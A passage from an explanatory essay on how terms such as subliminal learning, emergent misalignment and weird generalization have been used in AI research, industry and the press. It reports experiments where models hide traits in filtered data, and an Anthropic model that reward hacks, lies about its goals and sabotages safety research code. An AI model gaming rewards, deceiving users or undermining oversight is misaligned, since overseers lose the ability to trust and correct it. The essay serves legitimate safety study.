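Google DeepMind calls such habits "hereditary traits" and the process "spooky" generalization. The team considered subliminal learning as a possible explanation but concluded that the result was evidence against it, because Flash and Pro have different initial weights. Evans agrees that the case differs from the original effect, but told 80,000 Hours that it is a related phenomenon in which the data somehow carry subtle associations that the filters miss. That is plausible but unconfirmed, because the DeepMind team does not know which features of the data carry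 the habit. The case supports Evans's warning about relying on filters, but it is not subliminal learning as he and his co-authors defined it.

### Wider uses and new names

Other researchers have applied the term more loosely. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* uses it for cases where a model passes on a liking for Catholicism, the UK or Stalin to a model from a different family through normal-looking text. In response, a LessWrong commenter called this "subtle generalization" and guessed that it was "less spooky" because it was more predictable.

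Andrew Draganov and colleagues (2026) call a similar method "phantom transfer". A teacher model with a preference answers ordinary instructions, and a language model that has been given the preference then removes any answer that hints at it. Feng and colleagues recount that later investigation found subtle traces in the remaining answers, which people and language models can often identify by reading the answers. Two follow-up studies attribute the transfer between different models to these traces. If the studies are right, phantom transfer falls outside the original definition of subliminal learning.

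"Logit-linear selection" uses the teacher to select existing training data rather than write new data. Researchers start with pairs of better and worse answers and keep those where a trait prompt most increases the teacher's preference for the better one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a small Olmo model to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs this way. Training on the selected pairs made five models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the prompt, and four of the five were unrelated to the Olmo model.

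Feng and colleagues group all these effects under "covert influence", a term they take from Shah and colleagues (2026), and keep "subliminal learning" for the number experiments. The division is sensible because a shared base model matters a great deal in the number experiments and much less in the other two methods. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) instead classifies subliminal learning as a form of out-of-context reasoning. That fits the idea of inferring a hidden fact from indirect evidence, but the student's drift towards owls is hard to call reasoning.

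The original effect also goes beyond favourite animals. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on numbers changed the pictures a model generated. *Beyond owls*, an October 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński, Evans and others, extends the claim to learned capabilities and backdoors.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct challenge. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights, and its "rank" sets the size of that addition. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks. When the sequences came from a teacher model with a preference for cats, the student named cats in 39.0% of answers at rank 8 but only 1.2% at rank 256, against 9.5% for the untrained model. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did not transfer the preference.

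The effect also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time without one. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of particular settings. They acknowledged that they could not inspect OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original effect was strongest and most consistent.

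A group at Carnegie Mellon replied in a post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, and then in the November paper by Feng and colleagues. They pointed out that the June study had used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. With 25,800 sequences, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student.

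So far this agrees with the June paper about full fine-tuning. But when they used 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly, as did every LoRA rank they tested. Repeating 10,000 sequences for up to 40 passes did not have the same effect. They propose that a student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorize the numbers. More examples, or tighter limits on how far the weights can move, favour a simpler solution, and liking cats appears to be one. Consistent with this, penalizing changes to the weights made a rank-256 student acquire a preference that it otherwise barely learned.

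This refutes the claim that the effect requires LoRA, but not the finding that it is fragile. Feng and colleagues report results for each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen more than what a developer should expect. Even if the effect did require LoRA, it would not be harmless, because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA.

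### How numbers can carry a preference

An early explanation was "token entanglement", in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, such as "087". According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training only on tokens that were not entangled, and the effect persisted. Schrodi's group traced the signal instead to rare "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. When they excluded these tokens from training, the effect disappeared. This may be why new sequences help more than repeated ones, since each adds more positions where only the true favourite fits.

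Blank and colleagues then studied how such tokens change a preference. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a constant steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed this vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the numbers the teacher generated no longer passed on the trait. This account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not make the model favour those animals, and students did not learn to favour them either. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the teacher and student need to share a base model. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) builds on this account by treating the student's task as recovering a vector from noisy evidence.

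The steering account may not hold for every model. Hadley and Gultepe tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and found the expected vector only in students whose teacher they had steered directly. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without the vector.

Hadley and Gultepe's other experiment tested whether the signal depends on meaningful associations. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken such learned associations, but when the researchers added the same noise to teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They concede that this does not prove that accidental structure is the only cause, but the result is hard to reconcile with a signal made of ordinary associations.

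The teacher's numbers can be decoded even though they have no ordinary meaning. Hu and colleagues showed that, in expectation, no system prompt predicts the numbers better than the one that produced them. A candidate prompt's expected error is a constant plus a measure of how far its predictions differ from the teacher's. Under mild assumptions, that measure is zero only for the original prompt. The researchers therefore searched for the prompt that best predicted the data, and in 18 of 20 runs they found one that named the right animal.

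The search also worked on numbers from Llama models, even though students trained on those numbers in the standard way had barely changed. The preference was therefore present in the data even though the students hadn't learned it. When Hu and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into the model's internal representations, these students acquired the preference too.

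The 2025 warning that filtering might fail "even in principle" holds for filters that examine only the text, but a developer with access to the teacher's original model can search for the hidden prompt before training a student. The search was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

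## How AI companies, the press and policymakers took up the terms

Researchers outside Evans's group have used all four terms, but AI companies have used "emergent misalignment" the most. OpenAI published a large study of it four months after the February 2025 preprint, and Anthropic followed in November. Meta's researchers had already used "reversal curse" in its original sense in the title of their 2024 paper on remedies. Mainly specialists used "out-of-context reasoning", and the academic groups that adopted it gave it several meanings.

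### OpenAI adds an explanation

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, a summary published on 18 June 2025, credits Betley and colleagues with the term "emergent misalignment" and keeps their meaning. The full study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), defined misalignment more narrowly. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count. The grader was also stricter than the one Betley and colleagues used, so the percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable.

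The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested "Rob a bank" and "Start a Ponzi scheme". Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps partly because the obviously wrong ones led to more absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent.

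Another experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. The team rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate advice or insecure code, and it became misaligned too. In earlier experiments, another model had written the bad answers, so the trained model might have copied that model's misalignment along with its mistakes. (Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described a month later, shows that such copying is possible.) A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggested that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

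They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They strengthened each one and kept the ten with the most effect on misalignment. The strongest of these was most active on passages of toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature, and the public summary calls it "misaligned persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Suppressing it almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model, but worked less well on a model trained on bad legal information.

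The proposed explanation is that a base model learns many characters from its training text, some of them malicious. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character and also brings out its other behaviours. Some of the misaligned o3-mini models referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning, which fits this explanation, although Evans told 80,000 Hours that he "wouldn't read into it too much".

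The summary's subtitle oversimplifies the mechanism by describing emergent misalignment as controlled by a single feature. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did reduce it. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in a pattern that matched any single feature.

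Later work supports the general account in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. They found that fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening individual features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

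OpenAI's team also saw a use for the features as an early warning of misalignment. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the training mix, while insecure code had to make up a larger share. But with either kind of data, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the model's answers to the standard questions still showed no misalignment.

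The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on those questions. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to about 0.1%, and training it for as long on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to normal. The questions also lacked the coding cues that later revealed hidden misalignment in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, so the retraining may have removed less of the misalignment than the results suggested.

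*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* later appeared in the 2026 proceedings of ICLR, a machine learning conference, with the disputed term still in its title.

### Anthropic applies the term to cheating

Wang and colleagues also trained a model that cheated on real programming problems by getting high scores without properly doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it deceived people more and was more willing to sabotage oversight. The researchers put this result under the heading "Misalignment beyond emergent misalignment" because they reserved "emergent misalignment" for models that learn broad misalignment from bad code or advice.

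Anthropic used the term more broadly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, where "production RL" means the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses on its products. They trained a Claude model on automatically scored coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding.

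Evans described some of the model's behavior to 80,000 Hours. When a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible and that people would not like this. It then told the user that it aimed to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When the researchers used it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. It also cooperated with malicious actors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

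This fits the original definition, since cheating on coding tasks is a narrow behaviour that led to a broader one, lying about one's goals. The training is also much closer to how companies train models than fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure answers is. "Natural" is a relative term, because the researchers deliberately included tasks that the model could cheat on, but they did not write the bad behaviour into the training examples.

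The result also complicates an argument that Betley and colleagues made during the *Nature* peer review. They had distinguished emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization partly because their models did not appear to have goals. A goal did appear in the written reasoning of Anthropic's model, and it was the one that training had rewarded. Written reasoning does not prove what caused a model's behavior, but the two concepts are hard to separate in this case.

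### Misalignment that nobody intended

Both companies have also found misalignment in models they had not tried to misalign. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which they train to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Wang and colleagues discovered that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes suggested suicide to users who had not mentioned it, and thought the helpful-only training had probably caused this. The model scored 7% on their misalignment test, but they did not consider it broadly misaligned because its bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas.

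Evans told 80,000 Hours about a related problem with Anthropic's helpful-only models, some of which turned out to have malicious or negative tendencies of their own, beyond a willingness to help with harmful requests. Anthropic does not release these models, but its staff use them while developing new ones. Evans thinks that training a model to help with all kinds of bad activities probably gives it a somewhat bad disposition.

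The misalignment was usually mild. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 showed it only occasionally, mostly by saying it would like fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Controlled experiments on other models support Evans's explanation. Training them to comply with harmful requests produced some misalignment, while training them on the same amount of harmless data produced none that was obvious. Adding training in a consistent helpful-only character reduced the problem, so it is not an unavoidable result of removing refusals.

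These cases make it harder to separate jailbroken models from misaligned ones, as Betley and colleagues had done. But their jailbroken model was trained on few examples of harmful compliance, and a company that wants a model to refuse nothing trains it far more thoroughly.

Referee 1 for *Nature* suggested that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, might be another case outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, as the insecure-code models also did, and called itself "MechaHitler". The suggestion is a guess without evidence from Grok's training. Emergent misalignment has to come from training on something narrow, and xAI blamed a change to the code and instructions around the model, not the model itself.

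### Subliminal learning, with and without a teacher

Google DeepMind kept the original definition of subliminal learning in its June 2026 post on Gemini's habits, which lists the phenomenon as one of seven possible reasons why filtering fails.

Long and Paulo (2026) gave a broader definition in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary research note of 13 November 2026. They define subliminal learning as learning a behaviour from semantically unrelated data, with no mention of a teacher, and their experiment did not use one. They generated lists of random numbers from 0 to 999, trained a model to continue them, and estimated how much each number pushed the model towards naming, say, the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the training signal, such as those that pushed the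 model away from elephants. This could change the animal that the model named.

A random number generator produced these numbers, so they could not have contained another model's hidden preference. The information about elephants came from the researchers' choice of which numbers to skip. The experiment is therefore closer to logit-linear selection, which also selects existing data, than to the original owl experiment. As in the owl experiment, though, the most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point or the order of the data. If certain numbers had a fixed association with elephants, the same numbers should have worked best each time.

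### Headlines and a policy database

The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the reversal curse when the paper was new. It opened its article by claiming that language models "cannot generalize" from "A is B" to "B is A", without saying that this applies only to facts learned in training. It included that limit in the article's key points, where it mentioned that models can solve the task within a context window.

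Some of the overstatement came from the researchers themselves. In their abstract, Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse "a basic failure of logical deduction", which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that models can reverse a fact when it is given in the prompt. By August 2024, journalists were calling it AI's "Tom Cruise problem" and warning that it might doom the technology. The celebrity experiment had shown only that GPT-4 was better at naming a star's parent than at naming the star when given the parent.

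IBTimes UK claimed in the headline of its article on Anthropic's cheating model that "AI Was Hiding Dangerous Intent 70% of the Time". Readers could take this to be about AI in general, or about the Claude they use, but the article makes clear that the subject was one experimental model.

Subliminal learning attracted more colourful coverage. Scientific American covered the preprint in *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, and added a note on 16 April 2026 that the paper had appeared in *Nature*. The headline is accurate, but the article's opening comparison to students who pick up clues from a teacher's body language is less apt. Any attentive student can do that, while the numbers that passed on a preference for owls worked only on student models built from the teacher's own base model or a very close relative.

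In the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) reported on 5 June that models could acquire violent tendencies despite "zero references to violence in training data". That phrase fairly describes the filtered numbers used to fine-tune the students, but not the models' training as a whole, since a base model is trained on an enormous amount of text about violence. A second version of the headline says that AI models are "teaching each other" and that scientists "can't figure out why". Researchers generated the data and ran the training, so the models did not choose to teach anything. The paper also contains a theorem that explains part of the effect.

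Two days later the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad ran the same murder quotation as its headline, *أفضل حل هو قتله أثناء نومه* (2026). The article used an Arabic phrase meaning "unconscious learning", followed by the English term in brackets. The Arabic phrase emphasizes the state of the learner rather than a hidden signal in the data. The article also described the student as a smaller model than the teacher. Companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, but the owl experiment used two copies of one model.

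The term "emergent misalignment" appears on the website of at least one policy organisation, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models*, an entry dated 18 June 2025 in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, uses the term for harmful personas or behaviours that models develop "due to flawed training data". This omits the defining feature of the effect, which is that training on a narrow task leads to broad misalignment. The OECD's wording would also cover a model that gives bad medical advice because it was trained on bad medical advice.

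The entry is weak evidence that policymakers have taken up the concept, because an AI system wrote the summary, which carries a disclaimer that it should not be taken as the official view of the OECD or its members. OpenAI addressed policymakers more directly in September 2026, when *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will disclose misalignment and named policymakers among the people it wants to inform. The framework links to the 2025 study as one of OpenAI's earlier findings about misalignment, alongside its work on scheming and an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

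### "Weird generalization"

In December 2025 Evans and his co-authors introduced a broader term, "weird generalization". Emergent misalignment starts with training on narrow bad behaviour, and they wanted to know whether a model could also become misaligned when its training data contained none.

Evans and his collaborators wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite music and favourite philosopher, but left out politics. No single answer identified Hitler, since many people like Wagner, but together the answers fitted only him. After fine-tuning on them, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, and on political questions it talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. Evans told 80,000 Hours that about 70 facts were enough in one variation, and he guessed that fewer might work. The group got a similar effect with US presidents, including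 some who appear much less often in training text.

This combines two earlier ideas. The model has to infer an identity that is not stated in any training example, as in inductive out-of-context reasoning, and it then behaves badly in ways that do not appear in the data, as in emergent misalignment. A filter that checks one example at a time would find nothing to remove.

The Hitler experiment was contrived, and Evans says it is unclear whether anything like it would happen by accident. The group did find another example by accident, while working on something else. They had trained models to answer questions about birds using 19th-century names that are now rare, and some of the models began to act as if they lived in that century. Asked for a recent invention, they named the electric telegraph, and they expressed some of the period's views about women. The group does not yet know why this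 happened in some language models and not in others.

In a further experiment, the Hitler facts made up 3% of the training data and were formatted slightly differently from the ordinary material in the rest. The model then took on Hitler's identity only when a question had that formatting. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026) investigates what keeps a behaviour confined in this way. The researchers trained a model to cheat while a prompt assigned it a character such as "Competitor". The model scored 34.6 points on their measure of how far the cheating stayed with that character. In another version, they first trained the character to answer 8,000 web texts as the model normally would, and the score fell to 2.0. A character's habits seem to spread more easily the closer it is to the model's usual character.

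Outsiders have used other names for this family of effects. OpenAI was already writing about "misalignment generalization" in June 2025, Google DeepMind called its Gemini case "spooky" generalization a year later, and the subtitle of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* includes "contextual generalization". Many people evidently need a general term, but "weird generalization" has not become the standard one. It is also harder to apply consistently than the group's earlier terms, because whether a result counts as weird depends on what the observer expected.
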